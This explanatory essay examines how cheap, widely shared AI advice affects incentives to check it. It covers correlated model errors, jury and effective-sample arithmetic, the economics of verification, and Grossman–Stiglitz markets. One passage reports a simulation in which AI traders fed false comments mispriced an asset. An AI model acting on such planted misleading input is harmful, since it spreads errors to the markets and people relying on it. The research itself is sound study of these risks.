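# Incentives for independent judgment when AI advice is cheap and widely used

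## What is independent judgment, and what is it worth to a group?

People ask AI models for advice on diagnoses, contracts, investments, code and research. When many people take advice from the same model, or from models that make the same mistakes, each person has less reason to look for their own evidence, and the group can lose its ability to notice when the advice is wrong. Economists have studied closely related problems for decades in the economics of information, which examines when people gather information themselves and when they rely on what others have found.

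Hundreds of US hospitals use the same commercial program, the Epic Sepsis Model, to score each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 inpatient encounters in four health systems, reports that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. The program's accuracy varied a good deal between institutions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found only three earlier outside tests of the current version, and reports that 14.5% of the patients the program flagged had sepsis.

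Staff notice false alarms, but they would find it harder to notice that the program consistently misses one kind of patient. Suppose, as an invented example, that it gave low scores to septic patients who take a certain common drug. One hospital might see four such patients a year and attribute each late diagnosis to bad luck. Three hundred hospitals would together see 1,200 a year, enough to show a clear pattern, but somebody would first have to suspect the program, pull the records and compare them.

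*Independent evidence* is information about the question that a person did not get from the AI advice or from people who relied on it. A nurse who sees that a patient's skin has turned blotchy has independent evidence, and it is a *private signal* as long as nobody else can see what she saw. A *shared error* is a mistake that many people make at once because they rely on the same or similar models, as in the late diagnoses. *Deference* means acting on AI advice without weighing evidence of one's own, and *checking* means spending effort or money to find out whether advice is right.

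Opinions formed separately don't always rest on independent evidence. If two doctors who have never met put the same symptoms to the same AI model, their agreement adds almost no evidence, because both answers come from one source. Doctors who share an office and argue all day may still contribute independent evidence if each has examined the patient. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in online news, where readers see an AI label on a story along with earlier readers' verdicts. Agreement among readers may reflect a lot of human evidence or one AI prediction counted many times, and the tally looks the same in both cases.

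### Eleven people and one good adviser

Suppose eleven people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent of one another. By the binomial distribution, at least six of them will be right about 92% of the time, so their majority vote is more accurate than a single adviser who is right 90% of the time. With 25 such people, the majority is right 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the principle in 1785.

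Now give all eleven access to that adviser, an AI. Anyone who defers goes from 70% to 90%, so everyone who cares about being right has a reason to do it. If they all do, the vote is the AI's answer repeated eleven times. Every member has become much more accurate and the group slightly less. The cases in between, assuming that the AI's errors are unrelated to the people's, look like this:

| People who defer (of 11) | Majority is right |
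|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% |
| 1 | 94.2% |
| 2 | 95.0% |
| 3 | 94.5% |
| 4 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 91.1% |
| 6 or more | 90.0% |

Some deference to the AI helps the group, whose accuracy peaks when two people defer. Lu and colleagues measure the weight of a signal by the logarithm of its odds of being right. By this measure, an adviser who is right 90% of the time should count for log(0.9/0.1) / log(0.7/0.3), or about 2.6 times as much as a person who is right 70% of the time. The AI's answer therefore gets roughly the right weight when two or three people defer to it in the vote. If more do, it gets too much weight, and once six people defer, nobody else's evidence can change the result. But no individual has a reason to hold back after two others have deferred, since deferring raises the sixth person's accuracy by the same twenty points as the first person's.

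The result in this example depends on the numbers chosen. If the adviser is right 97% of the time, a group of eleven people who are each right 70% of the time is less accurate than the adviser, and it takes 21 such people to be more accurate. As models improve, it therefore takes a larger group to outperform them. The example also assumes that people's errors are unrelated, which is never quite true.

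### Counting opinions that overlap

A formula from survey statistics corrects for the overlap. Let n people estimate some quantity, with errors of the same typical size (variance σ²), and let ρ be the average correlation between two people's errors: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical. The variance of the group's average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A group of m people with unrelated errors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent opinions:

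m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.3, m is about 3.3. Recruiting more people barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ. Even with a correlation of 0.01, a thousand opinions are equivalent to only about 91 independent ones.

If just 55% of a large crowd repeats one adviser's answer and everyone else works alone, about 30% of all pairs consist of two copiers, so the average correlation is about 0.3. The effective number describes variance, though. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use the same formula and warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right, and that a handful of judges could not simply replace the full panel.

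### Do different models make different mistakes?

If the overlap came only from everyone using the same product, people could fix it by using several. Whether that works depends on how similar the models' errors are.

AI models often make the same errors, though how often varies with the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even more overlap among 15 models, where those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At the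 low end, *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that models agreed on errors 42–44% of the time, only 10 to 12 points above chance, and that pairs with a common ancestry overlapped no more than unrelated pairs.

Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture, but also when the models are more accurate, even if they share neither. In the newest measurement, Hossain and colleagues had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. Errors correlated at only 0.20 among five weaker open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), and at 0.07 between a strong model and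 a weak one. Adding the five weak models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent models, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the first three models alone.

Voting among models therefore gains little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while a simulation with independent errors gave about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Ten human labels on the same kinds of question were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so people's judgments also overlap, but less. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said,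 so some of the models' "errors" are probably reasonable disagreement. On questions about Colombian law, which have firmer answers, the majority of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough estimates by 15 small models, whose errors correlate at about 0.65 when extreme items are given less influence. In three of four sets of results, pooling the models removed almost none of their bias, whereas it would have reduced independent biases nearly fourfold.

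Question difficulty does not seem to explain most of the overlap in models' errors, though even models with nothing in common would share some errors on hard questions. When Kohli allowed for difficulty in the simulation, it accounted for 7 to 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset, depending on how finely the questions were sorted. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for it, the correlation among strong models did not change on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that how much excess agreement one finds also depends on what one assumes independence looks like, and on which models and questions one includes. Faulty questions inflate the figures too. Of the five questions that all 15 models missed in the Colombian test, one required a document that the models did not have and another was ambiguous.

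Models that give the same answer are not necessarily wrong. Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, describes an experiment by Cody Collier, who put everyday questions to 65 models. When the models were asked where to put $10,000, 98% of the answers that named anything named an index fund, which may well be good advice. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) finds that agreement beyond chance rose from 0.056 between two 2024 models to 0.178 between two 2026 models. The trend is hard to interpret because the models' agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor and the 2026 set contained more of the largest commercial systems.

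Philosophers also have doubts about the harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects to quick analogies with single-crop farming, and doubts that sharing one algorithm makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. A simulation by Kim and colleagues seems to show otherwise. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Random ranking is an odd baseline, though, because some applicants are unsuited to the job.

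### From the models to the people who use them

Models' shared errors become people's shared errors only if people adopt them, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three older models forecast 568 questions from the prediction platform Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Part of that difference may come from defining error as the forecast minus the outcome, since a surprising outcome then moves everyone's error in the same direction. Spiro also examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human forecasts had shifted toward the models' answers, but no further than a common movement toward the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are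 unusually good (they beat all three models), so the result is weak evidence about ordinary users.

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey in which 45% of US workers used AI for their work at least monthly. Much of this use is advice or close to it. In another Gallup survey, 49% of users said they used AI for search or research, and 39% for general help or problem-solving. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching than before, while most notice no change in mental effort. Less searching could mean that people gather less evidence or that they gather the same evidence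 faster, and none of these figures measures how much people defer to AI.

Whether people keep gathering evidence depends partly on who gains from it. In the sepsis example, the *private value* of testing the program is the harm the test prevents among one hospital's own patients. The *social value* also counts the patients of every other hospital that could use the result. With three hundred similar hospitals, the social value is about three hundred times the private value. A hospital that uses the result without helping to pay for the test is *free-riding*.

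The worry about cheap AI advice then comes down to an argument in five steps, and it can fail at any of them:

1. AI advice is cheap, and usually better than what a person would conclude alone.
2. Checking it costs time, money or expertise.
3. Most of the benefit of a check goes to people other than the one who makes it.
4. So few people check, and fewer than would be best for the group.
5. So errors that the models share go unfound, since other users hold the same wrong answer and a second model will often repeat it.

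## When does it pay one person to check AI advice?

Even a person who would get the whole benefit of a check may have good reason to skip it. Leave aside what the check is worth to other users. Let ε be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check finds and fixes the error, L the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c the cost of the check. On average the check prevents a loss of ε·d·L, so it pays when

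ε·d·L > c.

Suppose a small business owner asks an AI model how to fill in a tax return. A mistake would cost the owner $5,000, and an accountant who charges $100 catches and fixes 80% of mistakes. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $400, so the owner should pay for it. At a 1% error rate, it saves only $40 and isn't worth buying. The break-even error rate is c/(d·L), where c is the accountant's fee, d is the share of mistakes the accountant fixes, and L is the loss from a mistake, which gives 2.5% in this example.

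Around that rate, a more accurate AI leads to more mistakes in the tax returns. When the AI errs 2.6% of the time, the owner pays the accountant to check, and about 0.5% of returns still contain a mistake. If the AI's error rate falls to 2.4%, checking is no longer worth the fee, so the owner stops paying and 2.4% of returns contain a mistake. The average cost of mistakes rises from $26 to $120 per return, but the owner saves the $100 fee and ends up $6 better off. Unchecked returns would be as accurate as the checked ones only if the AI's error rate fell to about 0.5%.

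*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a fuller version of this choice, in which a worker decides how much of a task to hand to an AI and how hard to check the result. Tiny differences in how well workers spot errors can lead them to work very differently, for example by doing everything by hand or handing all of it over. The paper's formula also subtracts the cost of redoing the task after finding an error. If that took the business owner another $1,000 of work, the break-even error rate would rise from 2.5% to about 3.1%. An employee who would bear only part of the $5,000 loss has less reason to check than the employer would want.

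The simple rule also leaves out the chance that a check overturns correct advice. If the AI errs 1% of the time and the accountant wrongly changes 1% of its correct answers, the check prevents $40 of losses and causes about $50, so it would do harm even if it were free.

### When advice ends the search for evidence

A doctor who sees an AI's risk score can choose how many more tests to order, if any. *Rational inattention* is an economic theory of such choices. It assumes that people gather information until more of it is no longer worth the time, effort or money needed to get it.

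In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) apply the theory to a person who receives free AI advice, decides what else to find out, and then acts. They distinguish the *gross* value of a decision (the expected payoff from the final action) from its *net* value (that payoff minus the cost of gathering information). If a doctor does the investigating, the patient cares about the gross value, but the doctor acts on the net value. Advice can raise the net value while lowering the gross value, as in the tax example.

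Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers the average gross value when there are only two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy. In the simplest case, a doctor runs tests until sure enough either to treat or not to treat, and these two stopping points don't depend on how sure the doctor was at the start. If the AI's advice alone takes the doctor to or past a stopping point, the doctor runs no further tests but is at least as sure as those tests would have made them. Otherwise, the doctor keeps testing until reaching one of the same stopping points as without advice. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) had already shown for a narrower two-state problem that machine advice always improves overall accuracy, although it can make some kinds of error more common.

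The proof assumes that the cost of a test depends on how much uncertainty it removes, so the same test is cheaper for someone who is already nearly sure. That is plausible for time and attention, but laboratories charge a fixed fee. Suppose a condition is equally likely to be present or absent, a $100 test is right 99% of the time, and a wrong decision costs $5,000. Without AI, the doctor buys the test and is right 99% of the time. With advice from an AI that is right 98.5% of the time, the expected loss is only $75, so the doctor doesn't buy the $100 test and accuracy falls to 98.5%. If the price instead followed entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, a test that cost $100 before the advice would cost about $9 after it. The test would prevent $25 of expected losses, so the doctor would still buy it.

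With three possible states, quality can fall even under Chen and colleagues' assumptions about cost. In their example, a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot and low-risk patients a little, but harms a third group. A doctor cannot tell which group a patient is in without investigating. The AI identifies severe cases perfectly but cannot tell the other two groups apart.

| Patient | Share of patients | Payoff from treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
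|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |
| Low-risk | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Harmed by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |

Without AI, investigating is worthwhile for the doctor because it finds the severe cases and many of the low-risk patients who would benefit from treatment. The average gross value is 0.364 per patient, and subtracting the 0.244 cost of investigating leaves a net value of 0.120. With AI, the doctor treats every severe case immediately. Treatment would harm two in three of the remaining patients and the others have little to gain, so further tests are no longer worth their cost and the doctor treats none of them. Gross value falls 17.6% to 0.300, but net value rises to 0.300 because the doctor spends nothing on tests. Catching every severe case adds about 0.043 to gross value and preventing harmful treatments adds 0.026, but the low-risk patients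 lose 0.133 because those who would benefit go untreated.

The general result, which Chen and colleagues prove, is that the shape of a curve determines whether advice can lower the quality of a decision. The curve plots the gross value of the eventual decision against the doctor's starting belief. Advice moves the doctor to one of several new beliefs, which average out to the starting belief because nobody can predict which way honest evidence will move them. The average gross value with advice therefore lies on a straight line joining the curve's points for the new beliefs. If the curve is convex, meaning that it sags between any two points, the line never runs below it and advice cannot lower quality. If the curve bulges upward somewhere, the line can pass beneath the bulge, and some piece of advice will do harm.

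When there are two states, a belief is a number between 0 and 1, and the value of acting without investigating is a convex curve. Investigation replaces some stretches of that curve with straight lines between the stopping points, and the result is still convex. When there are three states, beliefs fill a triangle and the curve becomes a surface, which can bulge. In the treatment example, the doctor's starting belief sits on a bulge 0.064 above the line, which equals the loss in gross value.

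More informative advice does not reliably solve the problem. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some advice lowers quality, there is a series of increasingly informative signals along which quality first falls and then rises. In one such series, quality drops from 5.36 to 4.42, then rises to 5.72 when the AI reveals the whole truth. Advice can also leave the decision-maker worse off. With entropy costs, free advice never lowers the net value, but under some other cost formulas the same investigation costs more after advice than before. In one example with such a formula, quality and net value both fall by more than 20%.

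These patients and payoffs are hypothetical, so the 17.6% loss proves that the harm is possible but is little guide to its size in a real clinic. In another of the paper's examples, an AI draws attention away from serious cases and toward routine ones, and quality falls by only 0.6%.

### Do people check when it pays?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that cited sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. It also finds few direct studies of how consumers check advice from these advisors in real settings, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

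Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, come close to testing the rule. They paid 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each one was true. The estimates were reliable. For example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% chance of being true were true. Participants knew the estimates were reliable, so they had a good measure of ε. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%, which is the direction the rule predicts.

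In a second round, seeing the AI's estimates led people to use outside sources less often (for 63% of statements, down from 69%) and to spend less time (45 seconds on average, down from 48), but their accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. Each question had two possible answers, so the result fits the two-state theorem, though the participants were not the perfect reasoners the theorem assumes.

Their main mistake was to trust the AI too little. When it gave a statement less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true, they would have been right more often if they had copied it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in what they had found for themselves. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight, which is partly why the predictions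 did not improve their performance on average. In both experiments, people sometimes replaced good advice with a worse answer of their own, a harm that the simple rule leaves out.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found the opposite mistake in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

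In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, using stored answers instead. This time, those without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 3%.

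The other three experiments tested whether money would help. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The percentages below are shares of all questions.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
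| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, payment reminders (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it. They were also more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 in the one experiment that measured confidence.

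Paying people for accuracy reduced some of the harm. When reminded of the payment, people asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. In the last two experiments, payment closed about a third of the gap in accuracy between people with and without AI. In the first experiment, it closed less than a tenth, because people without AI improved as well. Payment barely changed the gap in willingness to decline to answer. The researchers had predicted that payment would encourage "I don't know" less when AI was available, but none of the three experiments supported this.

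The remaining mistakes were expensive by the experiment's standards. In the version with reminders, the average person with AI lost about 36 cents over six questions under the payment rule, compared with about 3 cents for the average person without it.

Looking up the answer may not have been worth the time. Correcting a wrong answer was worth 20 cents, so even someone certain that the advice was wrong, with an 80% chance of finding the right answer, would have gained only 16 cents on average. At $12 an hour, that pays for 48 seconds of searching. Declining to answer cost nothing, however, and was the better choice for anyone who thought their answer was less than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average. If that number is a fair guide to the probability they had in mind, most of them were mistaken to believe the AI but right to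 answer given that belief.

Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, so a person used to a chatbot that is usually right could reasonably trust it. Marcoccia and colleagues, however, argue that relying on advice this bad cannot be sensible delegation. Three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives. The experiments therefore measure what people do when an AI fails, not how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. If the advice were right 90% of the time, giving the AI's answer instead of saying "I don't know" would mostly produce more right answers. The researchers did not test whether people would do this as readily with advice that accurate, or record whether those who overrode the AI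 had checked other sources.

Wrong advice does harm in medical diagnosis as well as in film trivia. In a randomized trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

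A person's estimate of ε may therefore matter as much as the stakes. The fact-checkers saw a reliable probability for each statement and learned the right answer after each judgment, and they spent more time on statements for which the AI's answer was uncertain. The film participants saw a fluent answer with no error rate, which is how most AI advice reaches people. In the tax example, someone who puts ε at 1% when it is really 10% will skip a check worth $400 because they think it is worth $40.

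## Does the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox apply to AI advice?

In a stock market, someone who finds out that everyone else is relying on bad advice can profit from it. If every investor's AI model overrates a company, an investor who has studied the company's accounts can bet against its shares, and stands to gain more when more people have made the mistake. The size of the gain also depends on how much of the investor's knowledge the share price reveals to others.

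*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, argues that if prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could earn back the cost of finding it out. People would then have no reason to gather the information that prices are supposed to reflect.

### A price that gives information away

Traders in the model choose between a safe asset and a risky one. The return on the risky asset, u, has two parts:

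u = θ + η.

Any trader can learn θ (theta) by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn η (eta) in advance. For a drug company, θ might be what a careful reader could work out from published trial data, and η might be the luck of the next trial. Traders who pay are *informed*. The others see only the price, but they know from experience how prices and returns tend to be related. All traders are equally averse to risk, and the parameter a measures their aversion.

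The market then works like this:

1. Informed traders learn θ. When it is good they buy, which pushes the price up.
2. Uninformed traders see the higher price and infer that θ is probably good, so they get part of the information for nothing.
3. The amount of the asset for sale also varies for unrelated reasons, for example because some owners need cash. Uninformed traders can't tell whether a low price comes from bad news or from extra sellers. This variation is the *noise*.
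4. Traders switch between paying and not paying until both choices are equally good.

Each extra informed trader lowers the reward for the others. The price follows θ more closely, so uninformed traders can learn more from it, and more informed traders share the profits from trading with them.

Without noise, step 4 never settles. If some traders pay, the price moves only because of θ, so anyone who sees the price can work out θ. Those who pay could do just as well without paying, so they all stop. But then the price reveals nothing, and a trader who paid c would know something nobody else knew. Unless c is very high, that is worth paying for, so traders start paying again. Whatever share of traders is informed, even zero, some traders would want to switch.

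With noise, the price reveals only part of θ, so traders who pay for information keep an advantage. This advantage shrinks as more traders pay, so more join when it exceeds c and some drop out when it falls below c. For intermediate costs, the market settles with some traders informed and others not, which Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium."

Even without noise, traders can have a reason to pay for information, as long as prices don't fully reveal it. The 1980 model assumes that the amount a person will bet does not depend on how rich they are. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) assumes instead that people risk more money as they get richer, and finds that prices then combine traders' information imperfectly, so some traders still pay for information.

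### How much the price reveals

Let ρ² be the squared correlation between the price and θ. It is 0 if the price reveals nothing about θ and 1 if it reveals everything. Let n be the variance of the learnable part, θ, divided by the variance of the unlearnable part, η. Grossman and Stiglitz define a quantity m, which is larger when noise hides more, so that

ρ² = 1/(1 + m),

and they show that when some traders pay and others don't,

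m = (e^(2ac) − 1) / (1 + n − e^(2ac)).

Adding 1 to m gives n / (1 + n − e^(2ac)). Turning that fraction upside down gives ρ², and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

The left side is the share of θ that the price hides. An informed trader is uncertain only about η, while an uninformed trader is also uncertain about the hidden part of θ, so the uninformed trader's variance is 1 + n(1 − ρ²) times as large. Traders keep buying information until that ratio falls to e^(2ac), where the advantage of being informed is worth exactly c.

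With a = 1 and n = 1, ρ² is 0.895 if information costs 0.05 and 0.508 if it costs 0.2. Quadrupling the cost makes the share of information not revealed by the price, 1 − ρ², almost five times as large.

The formula does not include the amount of noise. More noise makes the price less informative at first, which raises the reward for being informed, so more traders pay for information until the price is exactly as informative as before. If c is 0.05, the variance of η is 1 and the asset's supply has a standard deviation of 0.1, 29% of traders pay. If that standard deviation doubles, 58% pay and ρ² is still 0.895.

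*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) argues that ChatGPT turns the scattered trades of small investors into coordinated ones. Because coordinated trades don't cancel out as scattered ones largely do, AI would add noise to the market in the Grossman–Stiglitz sense. The Grossman–Stiglitz model implies that more people would then find it worth gathering evidence, and that the price would be no less informative, provided enough traders can afford the evidence and know roughly how much noise there is.

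### Adding an AI that everyone can ask

The 1980 model needs only one change to include AI advice, which is to let everyone ask an AI that reveals part of θ at no cost. This extension does not come from Grossman and Stiglitz or any other source. Since everyone has the AI's answer, the price includes it and nobody can profit from it. The model then applies to the rest of θ, meaning whatever the AI leaves out or gets wrong, and n now measures the variance of that remainder, which is smaller when the AI is better.

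With the same numbers as before (a = 1, c = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for supply), the results are:

| Share of θ's variance that the AI reveals | n for the rest | Traders who pay | Share of the rest that the price reveals | Share of θ's variance still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 29% | 89% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 27% | 79% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 21% | 47% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
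| 95% | 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |

As the AI improves, the price reveals a smaller share of what the AI misses, but the total amount that stays hidden does not change until everyone has stopped paying for evidence. Multiplying both sides of the formula by n gives n(1 − ρ²) = e^(2ac) − 1, so the hidden variance depends only on risk aversion and the cost of evidence. Free answers replace bought evidence one for one until n falls below 0.105. After that, nobody buys evidence, and each improvement in the AI makes the price more accurate.

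As AI reveals more, the traders who gather evidence leave slowly at first and then abruptly. An AI that reveals half of what they could learn drives out only about 6% of them, while one that reveals 90% drives out all of them. A fairly steady number of these traders is therefore poor evidence that a market is far from the point where independent research stops.

In this example, losing independent research does no harm because traders know exactly how much the AI reveals. Suppose instead that they believe it reveals 90% of θ's variance when it reveals only 50%. Then nobody pays for evidence, and half of the variance stays hidden, compared with 10.5% if the AI did not exist. People in the film-trivia experiments made the same mistake when they trusted an AI that was nearly always wrong. In a market, though, the first trader to suspect the mistake can earn a great deal by checking.

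### Cheap answers and cheap evidence

AI can also lower c, the cost of acquiring information. An analyst can have a model read ten thousand company filings, translate a supplier's local newspaper or write a program that counts the trucks in satellite photographs. Analysts who use AI to gather evidence in this way can each find something different, even though they would all get the same answer if they asked it the same question.

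AI advice and cheaper evidence have opposite effects on the reward for independent research. While some traders still buy evidence, only a lower cost of evidence, c, reduces the share of θ's variance that stays hidden from the market. In the example, cutting c from 0.05 to 0.02 lowers that share from 10.5% to 4.1%. Cheaper evidence can also bring independent research back. When the AI reveals 90% of θ's variance, no trader will pay 0.05 for evidence about the rest, but some will buy it at any cost below about 0.048.

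Hedge funds seem to have gained from easier access to evidence. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares funds before and after they adopted generative AI. Hedge funds that adopted it earned abnormal returns (returns beyond a benchmark) 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than those that didn't, and prices became more efficient. Other kinds of fund gained nothing. Sheng and colleagues trace the advantage to staff with AI skills and to ChatGPT's strength in analyzing firm-specific information, so c may have fallen mainly for people who already knew how to use the tool.

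If one fund can get evidence cheaply, every fund soon has the same answer. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) cites Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that GPT-4 can predict share returns from company news, but that the predictions lose value as more traders use language models.

AI may also make one kind of evidence easier to gather and draw effort away from another. Huang and You (2026), in *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, find that mutual funds adopting AI gather more information about companies' near-term results and less about their long-term prospects. Share prices become more informative about near-term earnings and less so about the long term. The 1980 model cannot represent this shift because it has only one kind of information and one cost of acquiring it.

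A market can also reward evidence that does little good. Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether more informative prices are better for society. *The Market Is the Reward* draws on Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 distinction between discovering something that would otherwise stay hidden and trading early on news that will come out anyway. Both can be profitable, but trading on tomorrow's announcement a few hours early has little social value. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) describes earlier theoretical work in which traders spend too much on information as it gets cheaper, and trade on it too much. So even where dissent is profitable, people may not be rewarded for finding the evidence that a group most needs.

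### Evidence from markets

Laboratory markets behave roughly as the model predicts. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* summarizes studies in which people could pay for information before trading, including work by Page and Siemroth and by Corgnet and colleagues. Markets were more efficient when traders bought more information, but prices did not reflect everything traders privately knew. This fits the theory, in which prices must leave out some information for buyers of information to earn back their costs. The result doesn't test the formula, though, and prices could also have fallen short because the participants traded badly.

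A scarcity of informed traders may not always raise the reward for becoming one. The same paper describes a model by Mele and Sangiorgi in which traders dislike not knowing the odds they face. When the odds are uncertain enough, information becomes more worth buying as others buy it, and the market can settle at a high or a low level of research. A market at the low level would not automatically return to doing more research. This could matter for AI advice if its users have little idea how often it is wrong.

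Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which AI models do the trading themselves. It had one asset, traders who bought and sold at random, and a growing share of traders run by one of three language models. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the AI traders saw an accurate estimate of that value, the price tracked the true value more closely as their share grew. The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline, and one model traded in the wrong direction more than half the time.

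In a separate test with seven models, Ross and colleagues measured how similarly the models traded after allowing for their response to the gap between price and true value. More capable models traded more alike by this measure, whether or not the same company had made them. This agrees with the earlier finding that better models share more of their mistakes. But no trader in the simulated market could pay to find out whether the comments were true. The experiment therefore shows how much a dissenter could profit from a shared error, but it doesn't test whether any trader would become one.

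In *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, Alsahli (2026) argues that individual investors who let a chatbot do their analysis will make the same mistakes, so careful stock picking could become profitable again. This is a forecast based on the same logic as the 1980 Grossman–Stiglitz model, and he offers index funds as the precedent. These funds buy every share in a list whatever its price, and they held 55% of US fund assets at the end of 2025, up from 34% in 2016.

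The best data on how individual investors use AI advice suggest that many move into those same index funds. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She could match investors' questions and the AI's answers to the trades that followed. Because investors adopted the assistant at different times, she could also compare new users with investors who had not yet started using it. Adoption shifted investment toward index funds and away from individual shares by 7.6 percentage points.

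Baldinger calculates how much expected return people give up by holding too few assets for the risk they take. After adoption, this loss fell by 0.43 percentage points a year on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified investors. These are expected gains from a model of risk and return, so they don't depend on whether the market rose.

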